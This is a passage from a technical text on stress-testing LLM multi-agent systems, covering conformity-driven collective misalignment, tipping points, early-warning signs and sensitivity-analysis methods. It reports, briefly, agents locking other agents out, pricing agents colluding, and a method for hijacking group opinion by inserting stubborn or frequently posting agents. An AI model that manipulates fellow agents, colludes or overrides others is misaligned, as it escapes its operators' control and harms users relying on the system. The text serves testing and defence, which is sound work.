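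De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, varied the starting split of opinions in groups of 50 agents. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a shuffled list of the others' opinions and stated which of two opinions it supported. It had no memory and didn't see its own previous choice. Agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, they always moved towards the first. When 70% of the agents started with the second (a margin of 0.4), some runs went one way and some the other. When 90% did (a margin of 0.8), nearly all runs settled on the second, so a tester who tried only even splits would have found just one regime.

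The effect depended on both topic and model. The same model always ended up favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting point, and Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification.

Another test is to sweep a factor slowly up and then down, starting each step from the state where the last one ended. If the group switches at a higher value on the way up than on the way down, it has hysteresis, meaning its state depends on its history. De Marzo and colleagues varied the number of stubborn agents, which never change their opinion. They started with 50 regular agents and 30 stubborn ones on one side, reduced the stubborn agents to zero, added up to 30 on the other side, and then reversed the sequence. With the gender pair, the forward and reverse paths differed, so either side could hold the majority at the same number of stubborn agents.

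A gap between the paths can also arise because the tester moves to the next step before the group has settled. Repeating the sweep with twice as much time at each step is a good check, since a gap caused by this lag will shrink markedly. Some regime changes have no gap, because the group shifts gradually from one kind of behaviour to the other.

### Conformity and bias in nine models

De Marzo and colleagues then measured the rule behind these results. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, they recorded how often an agent chose the first opinion at each margin m. Almost all the curves fitted one formula:

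P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The parameter β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent ignores the others and picks at random, and at β = 1.6 with no bias it joins a unanimous group 96% of the time. The parameter h measures bias towards the first opinion. An agent with h = 0.05 is undecided when the second opinion leads by a margin of 0.05.

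From this rule one can work out when a group can get stuck on the side its members lean against. The average choice at margin m is 2P(m) − 1, so a large group stops moving when

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

If the right-hand side is drawn as a curve against m, the solutions lie where it crosses the diagonal. There may be one crossing or three. With three, the two outer ones are stable, and the middle one is the tipping point between them. Suppose h is positive, so that the bad state is the one with negative m. As h grows, the bad state and the tipping point move towards each other, meet and disappear. When they meet, the curve touches the diagonal and has slope 1, so β(1 − m²) = 1. This gives m = −s, with s = √(1 − 1/β). Putting that value back into the equation gives the largest bias at which the bad state survives:

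h_c = s − artanh(s)/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The bad state exists only if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than h_c. The boundary is 0.047 at β = 1.2, 0.138 at β = 1.5 and 0.266 at β = 2, so agents that conform more strongly can get stuck despite a larger bias.

De Marzo and colleagues plotted every model and opinion pair by its β and h on a phase diagram, a map of regimes. More than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B fell in the region with a stable bad state, as did about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the region's boundary, they took 20 random pairs for each model and ran each ten times with 95% of agents starting on the wrong side. Groups inside the region tended to stay on the wrong side, while those outside it recovered.

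The S-shaped rule also held at three temperatures, with five versions of the prompt and in groups of 20 to 500. But β and h changed somewhat with the prompt, so rewording it could move a pair across the boundary. Larger models in the same family tended to conform more.

In this work, "misaligned" describes a group that settles on the side its members lean against, whether or not that side is harmful. One of the 100 pairs, for example, is pizza versus pasta. The agents exchanged no arguments, and the models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum. The experiment is strong evidence that a majority can keep such agents on a side they lean against, but weaker evidence that a majority would lead agents doing real work to act dangerously.

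An attacker could exploit this effect by adding stubborn agents to a group. In the gender experiment, 35 stubborn agents were added to 50 regular agents and later removed, and the group stayed on its new side. In the energy experiment, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some pairs, fewer than 10% stubborn agents were enough to shift the group. Since agents respond to the opinions they see, a few agents that post very often could have the same effect as a larger number.

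### A worked example of a rare bad state

When β = 1.6 and h = 0.05, h is below the boundary of 0.167, so a bad state exists. The stable points are near m = 0.91 and m = −0.86, and the tipping point is near m = −0.135, which corresponds to about 57% of the agents starting on the wrong side. From there, the system is about equally likely to settle in either state.

Now let every agent start with a coin flip. The average starting margin is 0, on the good side of the tipping point, so the group reaches the bad state only by bad luck. That luck has two parts. The coin flips give the starting margin a variance of 1/N. Random choices during the first updates then push the margin around further. If one unit of time is N updates, these choices add variance at a rate of about 2/N, but a deviation also grows at a rate of about β − 1, so early pushes count for more than late ones. Added up with that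 weighting, they contribute 1/[(β − 1)N]. The total variance is

[1 + 1/(β − 1)]/N,

or 2.67/N here. The chance of ending in the bad state is then the chance that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and this variance falls below −0.135. The table also gives the results for half the bias, which moves the tipping point to −0.067.

| Agents | Chance of the bad state, h = 0.05 | Chance of the bad state, h = 0.025 |
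|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28% | 39% |
| 200 | 12% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 3% |

At h = 0.05, the same failure is common in a group of 50 and very rare in a group of 2,000. A tester who ran the larger group 1,000 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. But if the tester started 1,000 agents with 65% on the wrong side, more than 99.9% of runs would end in the bad state. A tester can therefore find this failure in far fewer runs by changing the starting state than by adding replicates, but this doesn't show how often the failure would occur from a normal start.

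These figures are approximate because the calculation treats the forces near the tipping point as linear and the noise as constant, which is least accurate for small groups. It also leaves out later escapes from the bad state, which will eventually happen by chance in a group of 50 but practically never in a group of 1,000. The biggest omission is that β and h may depend on group size. De Marzo and colleagues found that bias tended to fall as groups grew, while conformity held steady or rose. If h fell from 0.05 to 0.025 as the group grew from 50 to 1,000 agents, the risk would drop from 28% to 10%, rather than to 0.5% as it would if h stayed constant.

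The same model gives the number of stubborn agents needed to tip the group. Let z be the number of stubborn agents on the bad side per regular agent, and let m now include them. The equation becomes m = tanh[β(m + h)] − z(1 + m), and the good state disappears at z = 0.16, or about 8 stubborn agents for 50 regular ones. Removing them leaves the group in the bad state, and restoring the good state would take about 4 stubborn agents on the good side (0.08 per regular agent).

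*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect of size in a different game. Agents played in pairs, earned points when both chose the same one of two words, and remembered their recent rounds. To simulate large groups with little compute, the researchers first recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the share of runs that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the group grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

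Larger groups are more predictable, but not necessarily safer. If the favoured outcome is the harmful one, a large group will fail every time. In some cases, the favoured outcome changed with group size. Individual Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more preferred the other. Pilot runs should therefore include groups close to the size the developer plans to deploy.

### Where the conformity curve misleads

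The formula assumes that every agent sees the whole group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tests what happens when agents see only their own contacts. It simulates networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent learns how many of its contacts have shared a political post, then decides whether to share it too.

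An agent's chance of sharing the post depended on how many contacts it had as well as the fraction of them that had shared it. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared the post at most 1% of the time, while an agent with 20 among 100 did so 20 to 94% of the time, depending on the post. The researchers' predictions were badly wrong when they assumed that every agent responded like one with 155 contacts. When they based that response on the fraction of contacts that had shared, they predicted that the post would spread widely in every network from even the smallest seed (the share of agents that post first). When they based it on the number of contacts that had shared, they predicted that the post would hardly spread. Their predictions matched the simulations well, including most of the tipping points, when they used the response measured separately for each number of contacts.

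Whether an abrupt change occurred also depended on the network. On a sparse random network, three of the four posts reached gradually more people as the seed grew. On a denser network and on one with a few highly connected hubs, all four jumped from a small audience to most of the population.

Agreement can also come from bias alone. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) studied agents on a square grid, each of which saw the "yes" or "no" of its four neighbours and then chose its own. Three small models all reached strong agreement at low temperature, but the neighbours had little influence. They influenced Llama 3.1 8B the most, and the fitted rule implies that even this model would stick with its preferred word about 94% of the time when all four neighbours held the other. De Nobili checked for bias by swapping the two words throughout the experiment. In two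 of the three models, the groups' choices switched almost exactly with the words. A tester can swap any pair of labels in the same way, and a group that follows the word rather than its meaning is showing bias.

De Nobili's results also show that the common shortcut of looking for a tipping point where replicates differ most can be misleading. In all three models, variation between replicates peaked at temperatures where the bias weakened, but none of the models had a true phase transition.

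One of the three models was Mistral 7B, which responded strongly to its contacts in Baumann and Starnini's experiment. Conformity and bias therefore depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model, so a tester can't look them up by model name.

### Matching several patterns at once

Different rules can produce the same value of an order parameter. Prices can stay high because agents collude, or because copies of one model all happen to choose the same high price. Pattern-oriented modelling, which developed around older agent-based models, addresses this by requiring an explanation to match several patterns at once. To get a second pattern, the tester could make one agent cut its price and watch how the others respond. They might retaliate if they are colluding, but might not react if they only share a habit.

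The order of events is another useful pattern. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, added single rules to agents' instructions and checked the logs as well as the outcomes. In a simulation of cooperation spreading from partner to partner, some rules changed contributions in the first round, before any agent had seen what its partner did, so imitation couldn't have caused the change. In another simulation, rules that increased discussion didn't always make the group's opinions more extreme.

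### Sorting trajectories and measuring their structure

With hundreds of runs, a tester can sort trajectories into types. El and colleagues defined five types by whether a group had a clear majority at the start and at the end, and whether both majorities were on the same side. They treated any average opinion between −0.2 and 0.2 as a split, so that small fluctuations around zero didn't count as changes of side. Groups that lost or reversed their initial majority were not rare, with shares of up to 11 or 12% in two of the four models.

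Clustering algorithms can find types of behaviour that nobody defined in advance. *Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models* (Garrone, 2025) proposes describing each configuration by a set of measures and grouping similar ones. This can also reveal small, isolated groups with extreme behaviour, which matter most when testing for rare failures. An algorithm such as k-means, which assigns every run to one of a fixed number of clusters, may put a few strange runs in a large cluster of ordinary ones, so the tester should read the runs that fit their cluster worst. Once runs have regime labels, a classifier can learn which configurations lead to which regime.

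Garrone also uses computational mechanics, which measures how much structure a sequence has over time. It treats two histories as the same causal state if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows. The entropy rate measures how unpredictable the next step is once the past is known, and the statistical complexity measures how much information about the past is needed to predict what follows. For example, a group that switches sides every round and a group that picks a side by coin flip every round both spend half their time on each side. The switching group has an entropy rate of 0 and a complexity of 1 bit, because its current side determines the next. The coin-flipping group has an entropy rate of 1 bit and a complexity of 0, because its past doesn't help predict its next side.

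This regular switching can result from the test schedule. El and colleagues note that groups may oscillate when all agents update at once. A tester who sees this switching should therefore repeat the run with agents updating one at a time.

Computational mechanics needs long records that the tester can reduce to a few symbols, and it assumes that the statistics of the process stay constant. A group about to tip violates that assumption. Garrone's version also leaves out who interacts with whom. The method is better suited to comparing settled regimes than to detecting the moment of failure.

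### Early-warning signs

A system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. In the worked example, a small disturbance to the good state halves in about 0.9 updates per agent. With 15 stubborn agents on the bad side for every 100 regular ones, just short of the tipping point, halving takes 3.5 updates per agent. Longer-lasting disturbances increase both the variance of the order parameter and its autocorrelation, the correlation between successive values, so analysts look for rises in both.

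The evidence from other fields is mixed. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) reports slowing down in 88.2% of students before they dropped out. This is a detection rate, and a tester would also need to know how often the same signs appear in students who stay.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared five honey bee colonies that had severe mite infestations and eventually collapsed with five that survived. They scored each warning sign by the probability that it would rank a collapsing colony above a surviving one, so guessing scores 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 with daily data and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. These signs often appeared in collapsing colonies, but also in healthy ones. A fall in average temperature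 did better, at 0.57 and 0.66. Ten colonies are too few for precise scores, but the researchers' simulations support this result. A year of simulated data gave no lasting significant signal, and even in a simulation of 10,000 days the signals took about 1,600 days to become significant.

Some failures give no such warning even in theory. Slowing down precedes a tipping point that the system approaches gradually, but not a sudden shock, a rapid change in conditions or a random jump from one stable state to another. Failures that are rare by chance are often random jumps. In the worked example, an unlucky set of coin flips can put the group on the wrong side before the first update.

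Testers can measure how quickly a simulated group recovers by disturbing it on purpose. They can copy a run, change the opinions of a few agents in the copy and time how long the group takes to return to its earlier state. Repeating this at several values of a factor shows whether recovery slows as the factor changes, without waiting for natural fluctuations. This is usually the only practical option in a run of eight or ten rounds, which gives too few values to estimate a trend in variance.

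### Agents that talk and use tools

An order parameter can predict what a group will do only if groups with the same value have the same chance of each outcome. De Marzo and colleagues' groups meet this condition almost by design, because the agents have no memory and see only a list of opinions. Groups whose agents exchange messages meet it less well. El and colleagues fitted a similar conformity rule to their discussion groups, with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly contacts. The rule predicted an agent's next opinion with 75 to 86% accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, but only 61 to 77% when predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions. Even with the same agents, question and network, four repeat runs often produced different types of trajectory.

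Tools widen the gap, because part of the group's state then lies outside the agents, in files, account permissions and programs left running. In Anthropic's experiment on agents with contradictory orders, a count of how many agents supported each programming language would not have shown that one agent had already locked the others out. Agents can also agree completely while making no progress. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) tracks repeated loops, streaks of failed tool calls and searches that return little new information, none of which a vote margin would show. Among failed runs that had triggered a warning, on average 47 to 64% of the text the models processed came after the first warning, depending on the task level.

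A tester can check whether an order parameter is good enough by finding two runs that have the same value of it but different histories, and saving the full state of each, including files and memories. The tester then continues each run 20 times from its saved state. If 2 of the 20 continuations fail for one run and 15 for the other, the order parameter leaves out something that affects the chance of failure. Comparing the two saved states may show what is missing, such as a revoked password or an old message still in the agents' memory, and the tester can then add a measure of it.

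## Varying one assumption at a time

Pilot runs show which regimes a group has, but not which assumptions move it from one regime to another. Local sensitivity analysis identifies those assumptions with the least computation. The tester picks a baseline configuration, changes one factor, and restores it before changing the next. If the outcome shifts by more than chance can explain, the changed factor must be the cause.

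This clarity helps explain why the method is so common. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 34% changed one factor at a time. They consider this valid only for linear models, in which the effects of the factors add up, and only 7% of the papers clearly used a linear model.

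### Procedure and cost

The natural baseline is the configuration the developer plans to deploy. For each factor, the tester picks several levels across its range, including both ends, because two levels can't show whether a response is gradual or abrupt. The tester runs several replicates at each level and plots every result, as in the pilot runs.

With 10 factors, 5 levels and 20 replicates, the cost is

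10 × 5 × 20 = 1,000 runs.

If one of the five levels is always the baseline, these runs cover 41 configurations, and 200 of the runs repeat the baseline. The repeats are useful because every comparison depends on the baseline. The tester should spread them over the whole test period, in case the provider of a hosted model changes it partway through. Testing every combination of levels would require about 9.8 million (5^10) configurations, before any replicates.

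Twenty replicates are enough to reveal a common failure but not a rare one. If 1% of runs at a given level fail, the tester has only an 18% chance of seeing a failure in twenty runs. The plots should therefore show the severity score as well as the number of failures.

Using the same random draws for both versions in a paired comparison makes small differences between them easier to see. Ye and colleagues did this by giving them the same seed, a number that fixes the simulation's own random draws. Some noise can remain because the models' word choices may still differ.

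### Small steps and wide sweeps

Some testers change each factor only slightly, to estimate a derivative, which is the rate at which the outcome changes near the baseline. If Y(x) is the average outcome when the factor has the value x, and d is the size of the step, the estimate is

[Y(x + d) − Y(x)] / d.

With n replicates at each of the two values and a standard deviation of σ between runs, the standard error of this estimate is σ√(2/n)/d, so halving the step d doubles the standard error.

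Suppose each extra pricing agent raises the average markup by 1 percentage point, and single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 runs at each group size, the difference in average markup between two sizes has a standard error of 3.2 points. A tester comparing 8 agents with 9 would then see the markup move in the wrong direction 38% of the time. Comparing 8 agents with 28 would show a difference of about 20 points, far larger than the standard error. Measuring the effect of one extra agent with the same relative precision would take 400 times as many runs.

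Even a precise derivative describes the response at only one point. Saltelli and colleagues point out that it changes along the factor's range if the response is curved, and with the other factors if they interact. A slope measured just to one side of a tipping point doesn't indicate the jump at that point. Wide sweeps are therefore more useful for stress testing.

A sweep should also include values between the two ends of its range. In the harvesting model by van Voorn, Ligtenberg and ten Broeke, described earlier, the population dies out if the resource doesn't spread at all, and also if it spreads too fast. A tester who compared only the two ends would find zero agents at both and conclude that the speed of spread had no effect, although it determines whether the population survives.

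### A test on a simulated forum

Tomašević and colleagues applied the method to their technology forum, with a baseline and ten variants that each changed one setting. Replacing the agents' personas with neutral ones cut average toxicity by 46.7% and left the number of comments nearly unchanged. Lowering the temperature from 0.6 to 0.3, or raising it to 0.9, had little effect on toxicity. The number of comments per day more than doubled under a setting that favoured comments over new posts by 50 to 1.

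One of their factors shows why a tester should try both directions. The simulation gives each agent a budget of 1 to 10 actions per round, with the probability of a budget of k proportional to k^(−s). Lowering s from its baseline of 2.5 to 1.5 raised the number of comments by 94.5%, while raising it to 3.5 made no clear difference. A tester who had tried only the higher value might have dropped the factor. Much of the asymmetry arises because equal steps in s change the average budget by unequal amounts. The average is about 1.5 actions at the baseline, 2.5 when s is 1.5, and 1.2 when s is 3.5.

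These results hold only near this test's baseline, which differed greatly from the main simulation. To save time, the researchers ran the variants for 10 days instead of 30. The short baseline averaged 4.7 active users per day and a toxicity of 0.46, compared with 37 users and 0.14 in the full simulation. Neutral personas might have a different effect in the larger, less toxic forum.

### Comparison with regression and variance-based analysis

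Van Voorn, Ligtenberg and ten Broeke used their 15-factor harvesting model to compare one-at-a-time sweeps with two methods that vary all factors together, regression and variance-based analysis. The outcome for all three methods was the number of agents. Regression fits a formula that predicts the outcome from the factors. Variance-based analysis divides the variation in the outcome among the factors and their interactions.

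| Method | Runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 1,650 | 11 of the 15 factors had a threshold beyond which the population died out |
| Regression | 5,000 | A linear formula explained less than half of the variance, and one with 606 coefficients explained 70% |
| Variance-based | 17,000 | Interactions caused more than half of the variance, but many estimates were imprecise |

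The sweeps took the least computation and revealed the most about how the model worked. For example, the variance-based analysis identified the energy needed for harvesting as important but couldn't show why. The sweep showed that when harvesting took little energy, the population swung so widely that it died out, and when harvesting took a lot, the resource could support fewer agents. The sweep for the energy needed to move showed no such decline, because agents moved less when moving took a lot of energy.

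The skewed results caused problems for the other two methods. Many configurations ended with no agents and a few with thousands, so 14 of the 1,000 configurations in the regression sample produced a quarter of the variance. The researchers had also narrowed the range for the initial number of agents, because almost 90% of runs using the full range ended in extinction. That was reasonable for studying population size, but someone looking for failures would want to keep those runs.

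Chance can decide whether a system fails in a particular configuration even when its average effect is small. Differences between replicates accounted for less than 1% of the variance across the regression sample, but when the researchers ran 10,000 replicates at one setting near the extinction threshold, some populations died out and others settled around 100 agents.

The three researchers recommend starting with sweeps and adding a method that varies all factors together, because only that method revealed the combinations that produced extremely large populations. Saltelli and colleagues go further and consider varying factors together essential whenever a model has interactions. For a stress test, sweeps are worth the modest effort because they locate thresholds. But they are a poor basis for deciding which factors to drop, since a factor that looks harmless alone may be dangerous in combination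 with another.

### A failure that needs two changes

The conformity rule from the previous section provides an example. A group can get stuck on the side its members lean against if their bias h is below a boundary that rises with their conformity β. Suppose the baseline is β = 1.2 and h = 0.2, and the tester starts each run with 95% of agents on the wrong side to see whether the group recovers. In a large group, the majority margin m changes at the rate

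dm/dt = tanh[β(m + h)] − m,

where one unit of time is one update per agent. The last column of the table shows how long the group takes to return to an even split, after which it continues to the right side.

| Configuration | β | h | Boundary for h | Lasting bad state | Updates per agent to reach an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.047 | No | 5 |
| More conformity | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.167 | No | 13 |
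| Less bias | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.047 | No | 74 |
| Both changes | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.167 | Yes | Never, except by a rare chance escape |

Each change is safe alone, but together they allow a lasting bad state. If the tester's ranges are 0.8 to 1.6 for β and 0.05 to 0.35 for h, about a tenth of the combinations allow it. A tester who varies one parameter at a time from this baseline will find none of them, however many levels and replicates they add. The β sweep holds h at 0.2, which is above the boundary for every β in the range, and the h sweep holds β at 1.2, where the boundary is just below the lowest h tested.

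A tester can't set β and h directly, but De Marzo and colleagues found that a larger model can raise β and a new topic can change h. A developer might test a larger model on the old topic and the old model on a new topic, see the group recover both times, and then deploy the larger model on the new topic without having tested that combination.

The recovery times do contain a warning sign. The first three rows have the same result under a yes-or-no criterion, but the third group takes about 15 times as long to recover as the first. If two changes each bring the severity score closer to failure, the tester should try them together, even if neither causes a failure alone.

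Varying one assumption at a time can miss failures that occur only when several assumptions change together, especially in systems with overlapping safeguards. Suppose agents that issue refunds have a spending limit, and a person also approves every payment. If either safeguard is enough to stop excessive payments, removing just one changes nothing and makes it look unnecessary, but removing both could let the agents empty the account.

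### How much of the space the method misses

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) makes a general case against the method using geometry. If each factor's range has length 1, all possible configurations of k factors form a cube with k dimensions. When the baseline is at the centre, a change to one factor can move the configuration at most ½ away from it. Every configuration tested therefore lies inside a ball of radius ½ that touches the faces of the cube but never reaches its corners. The ball fills this share of the cube:

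π^(k/2) / [2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is 79% for two factors, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten. The sweeps don't even fill the ball, because they run only along k straight lines through its centre. Saltelli (2016) describes this as "a state of total blindness" about what the model does when all its factors can vary.

That description is too strong for a stress test, because any finite set of configurations, even a random one, covers none of the cube's volume. The only dimensions that matter are also the factors that affect the failure, which may be far fewer than those on the tester's list. The test's usefulness depends on whether the tested points can land where the failures are. One-at-a-time sweeps work well if a single extreme value is enough to cause the failure, but they can't find a failure that needs several factors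 to be far from the baseline at once.

### Using several baselines

Repeating the sweeps from a second baseline recovers part of the loss. In the conformity example, a second baseline chosen at random from the same ranges would have about a 69% chance of exposing the bad state, and two such baselines would have about a 90% chance.

The gain is smaller when a failure needs more factors. Suppose there are ten factors with five levels each, and a failure occurs whenever k particular factors each have one particular level. A sweep can reach the failure only if at least k − 1 of those factors already have the right level at the baseline. For a random baseline, the probability of this is

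(1/5)^k + k × (1/5)^(k−1) × (4/5).

The table compares sweeps from one and five random baselines with 205 configurations chosen entirely at random, as many as five sets of sweeps would use.

| Factors needed | Share of configurations that fail | Chance of finding it: one baseline | Five baselines | 205 random configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
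| 3 | 0.8% | 10% | 42% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 3% | 13% | 28% |

Random configurations are better at finding these combinations, but sweeps make it easier to see which factor caused a change. A developer's usual baseline will probably do worse than the table suggests, because developers choose settings where the system already works. Additional baselines should therefore differ from the first in many factors at once. Good candidates are another customer's setup or a configuration that nearly failed in the pilot runs. With enough baselines spread across the whole configuration space, the design becomes a form of global sensitivity analysis.

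Varying an assumption from a single baseline can miss its effect. In Ye and colleagues' social network experiment, changing how many past rounds the agents remembered moved GPT-5.2 agents' tendency to interact with others of the same opinion by only 0.009, which was not statistically significant. With each of the other three models, it moved by a significant amount, between 0.063 and 0.092. A tester who used only GPT-5.2 as the baseline would have concluded that memory length didn't matter.

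## Varying all assumptions together

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the factors at once over their full ranges and calculates how much of the variation in results comes from each factor and how much from combinations of factors. It can find failures that one-at-a-time sweeps miss. In the conformity example, sweeps from one baseline found none of the combinations that allow a lasting bad state, but thirty random configurations would have a 96% chance of including at least one.

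Varying all the assumptions together at random makes it harder to tell which ones affected the results. The Morris method roughly ranks the assumptions by their influence, using about a hundred configurations. Sobol' indices give each assumption's share of the variance in the results but usually need thousands of configurations.

### An example with an interaction

Suppose a tester varies two assumptions about the pricing agents: whether they have a private channel, and whether they all run on the same model. The table shows hypothetical average markups, in percentage points.

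| | Different models | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| No private channel | 4 | 4 |
| Private channel | 8 | 24 |

The channel raises the markup by 4 points when the models differ and by 20 when they are the same. Using the same model makes no difference without a channel and adds 16 points with one. The two factors interact, meaning the effect of each depends on the other.

### The Morris method

The Morris method, published by the statistician Max Morris in 1991, repeats one-at-a-time changes from many random starting points. The tester first rescales each factor to run from 0 to 1 and picks a few levels. From a random configuration, the tester changes one factor by a step Δ, leaves it changed, then changes a second factor, and continues until every factor has changed once. With k factors, this path has k + 1 configurations and gives one elementary effect per factor:

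E_i = [Y(after changing factor i) − Y(before)] / Δ,

where Y is the average result of a configuration and Δ is negative for a downward step. With r random paths, the cost is r(k + 1) configurations. Testers usually choose 5 to 15 paths, so ten factors and ten paths take 110 configurations.

In the pricing example, one path might start with different models and no channel (4), add the channel (8) and then switch to one model (24). The elementary effects are 4 for the channel and 16 for the model. A second path might start with one model and the channel (24), remove the channel (4) and then switch to different models (4). Its effects are 20 for the channel and 0 for the model.

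The tester then calculates two numbers for each factor. The mean absolute effect measures the factor's overall influence, here 12 for the channel and 8 for the model. The standard deviation of the effects, which is 8 for both factors over the whole table, measures how much that influence depends on the starting point. A large standard deviation indicates either an interaction or a curved response, but the method doesn't distinguish between them or identify the other factor in an interaction.

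The mean has to use absolute values because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose two teams of agents exchange measurements, each team works in either metric or imperial units, and the system loses $10 whenever the units differ. Switching one team's units raises or lowers the loss by $10, depending on which units the other team uses. The plain mean effect is 0, but the mean absolute effect is $10.

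Ten paths are too few to show that a factor doesn't matter. If it matters in only 5% of the configuration space, there is about a 60% chance that all ten of its elementary effects will be zero.

### Sobol' indices

Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', divide the variance of the results among the factors. If the factors vary independently, the variance splits into

V(Y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + ... + V_12...k,

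where V_i comes from factor i alone, V_ij comes from the interaction between i and j, and later terms come from larger combinations. Ten factors produce 1,023 terms, so testers usually estimate only two indices per factor:

S_i = V[E(Y | x_i)] / V(Y)

T_i = E[V(Y | all factors except x_i)] / V(Y)

The first-order index S_i measures how much the average output varies across the values of factor i, where each average is taken over everything else. The total index T_i measures the variance that remains, on average, when everything except factor i is held constant, so it includes every interaction that involves factor i.

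If the four combinations in the pricing example are equally likely, the mean markup is 10 and the variance is (36 + 36 + 4 + 196)/4 = 68. The average markup is 4 without the channel and 16 with it. The variance of these averages is 36, so the channel's first-order index is 36/68, or 0.53. For the choice of model, the averages are 6 and 14, their variance is 16, and the index is 16/68, or 0.24. The remaining variance of 16 comes from the interaction between the two. The total indices are (36 + 16)/68 = 0.76 for the channel and (16 + 16)/68 = 0.47 for the model. They sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

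In the two-team example, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1. The average loss is $5 whichever units a team uses, so neither factor seems to matter unless the two are considered together. A low first-order index alone therefore doesn't justify dropping a factor.

The indices also depend on how the tester weights the configurations. If only a tenth of the pricing configurations have a private channel, the first-order index of the model choice falls from 0.24 to 0.03, even though the agents behave exactly as before. Because the indices measure variance, they can also be close to zero for a factor that controls a very rare failure. Such failures require different measures.

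### Estimating the indices from a sample

The usual design is Saltelli sampling. The tester draws two independent tables, A and B, each with n random configurations as rows and k factors as columns. For each factor i, the tester makes a hybrid table, AB_i, by copying A and replacing its column i with column i from B. Running all k + 2 tables means running n(k + 2) configurations.

A row of A and the matching row of AB_i differ only in factor i, so comparing them is a one-at-a-time change from a random baseline. The matching rows of B and AB_i share only factor i, so any correlation between their results must come from that factor. This leads to two estimators, which *Electrothermal Compact Drift Model of TiO₂ Memristors* (2026), a paper on an electronic component, writes as

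S_i ≈ (1/n) Σ y_B (y_ABi − y_A) / V(Y)

T_i ≈ (1/2n) Σ (y_A − y_ABi)² / V(Y),

where each y is the result for one row and the sums run over the n rows.

The tester should subtract the overall mean from every result before estimating sensitivity indices. In the memristor model, the mean peak temperature was 20 times its standard deviation. With n = 1,024 and three factors (5,120 evaluations), the 95% interval for one first-order index ran from −0.97 to 2.67 without this correction and from 0.80 to 0.94 with it. A cooperation rate that stays near 98% could widen the interval in the same way.

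Such intervals come from the bootstrap. The tester draws n rows at random with replacement, keeping each row's k + 2 results together, and recalculates the indices. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. Estimates can fall below zero even though the true index can't. The tester should report them unchanged, because setting an imprecise negative estimate to zero makes it look like firm evidence that the factor has no effect.

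The number of rows needed depends on the model. In the pricing example, the standard error of the channel's total index would be about 0.13 with 100 rows and 0.04 with 1,000, even if runs did not vary by chance. Many intervals for the harvesting model from the previous section were still wide with 1,000 rows, so n = 1,000 is not excessive.

Interactions also matter much more in some models than in others. In that harvesting model, the first-order indices summed to only 0.46. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), which models how AI-generated data contaminates later AI models, the six first-order indices summed to 0.95, and two of the factors had total indices below 0.04 and could safely be fixed. The output was a formula that a computer evaluates almost instantly, so a large sample took almost no computing time. Free software, such as the Python library SALib, handles the sampling and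 the estimates. *NL4Py* (Gunaratne and Garibay, 2018) used SALib for a simulation of wolves and sheep with seven inputs, and the library would work equally well for a table of agent configurations.

### Separating factors from chance

The formulas above assume that Y is fixed for each configuration, but runs of the same agents differ by chance. This noise inflates the total indices. Suppose single pricing runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier example, and the tester adds a third factor that has no effect. With one run per configuration, this factor would have an apparent total index of 100/168, or 0.60. Averaging 20 replicates would reduce this to 5/73, or 0.07. The Morris method has the same weakness. With single runs, the third factor would appear to have a mean absolute effect of about 11 points, almost as large as the channel's real effect of 12.

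One remedy is to average over enough replicates. Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*, describe a way to choose the number, which they call consistency analysis. The tester produces 20 batches of n runs for several values of n and looks for the smallest n at which the batches hardly differ. To compare two batches, the tester calculates

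A = P(b > c) + ½P(b = c),

where b and c are random results from each batch. Identical batches give 0.5, and by convention a value of up to 0.56 counts as a small difference.

This convention is unsuitable for rare failures. For a yes-or-no outcome, A equals ½ plus half the difference between the two failure rates, so the limit of 0.56 allows a difference of 12 percentage points. If 1% of runs fail, batches of 20 will almost always pass the check, even though most of them contain no failures.

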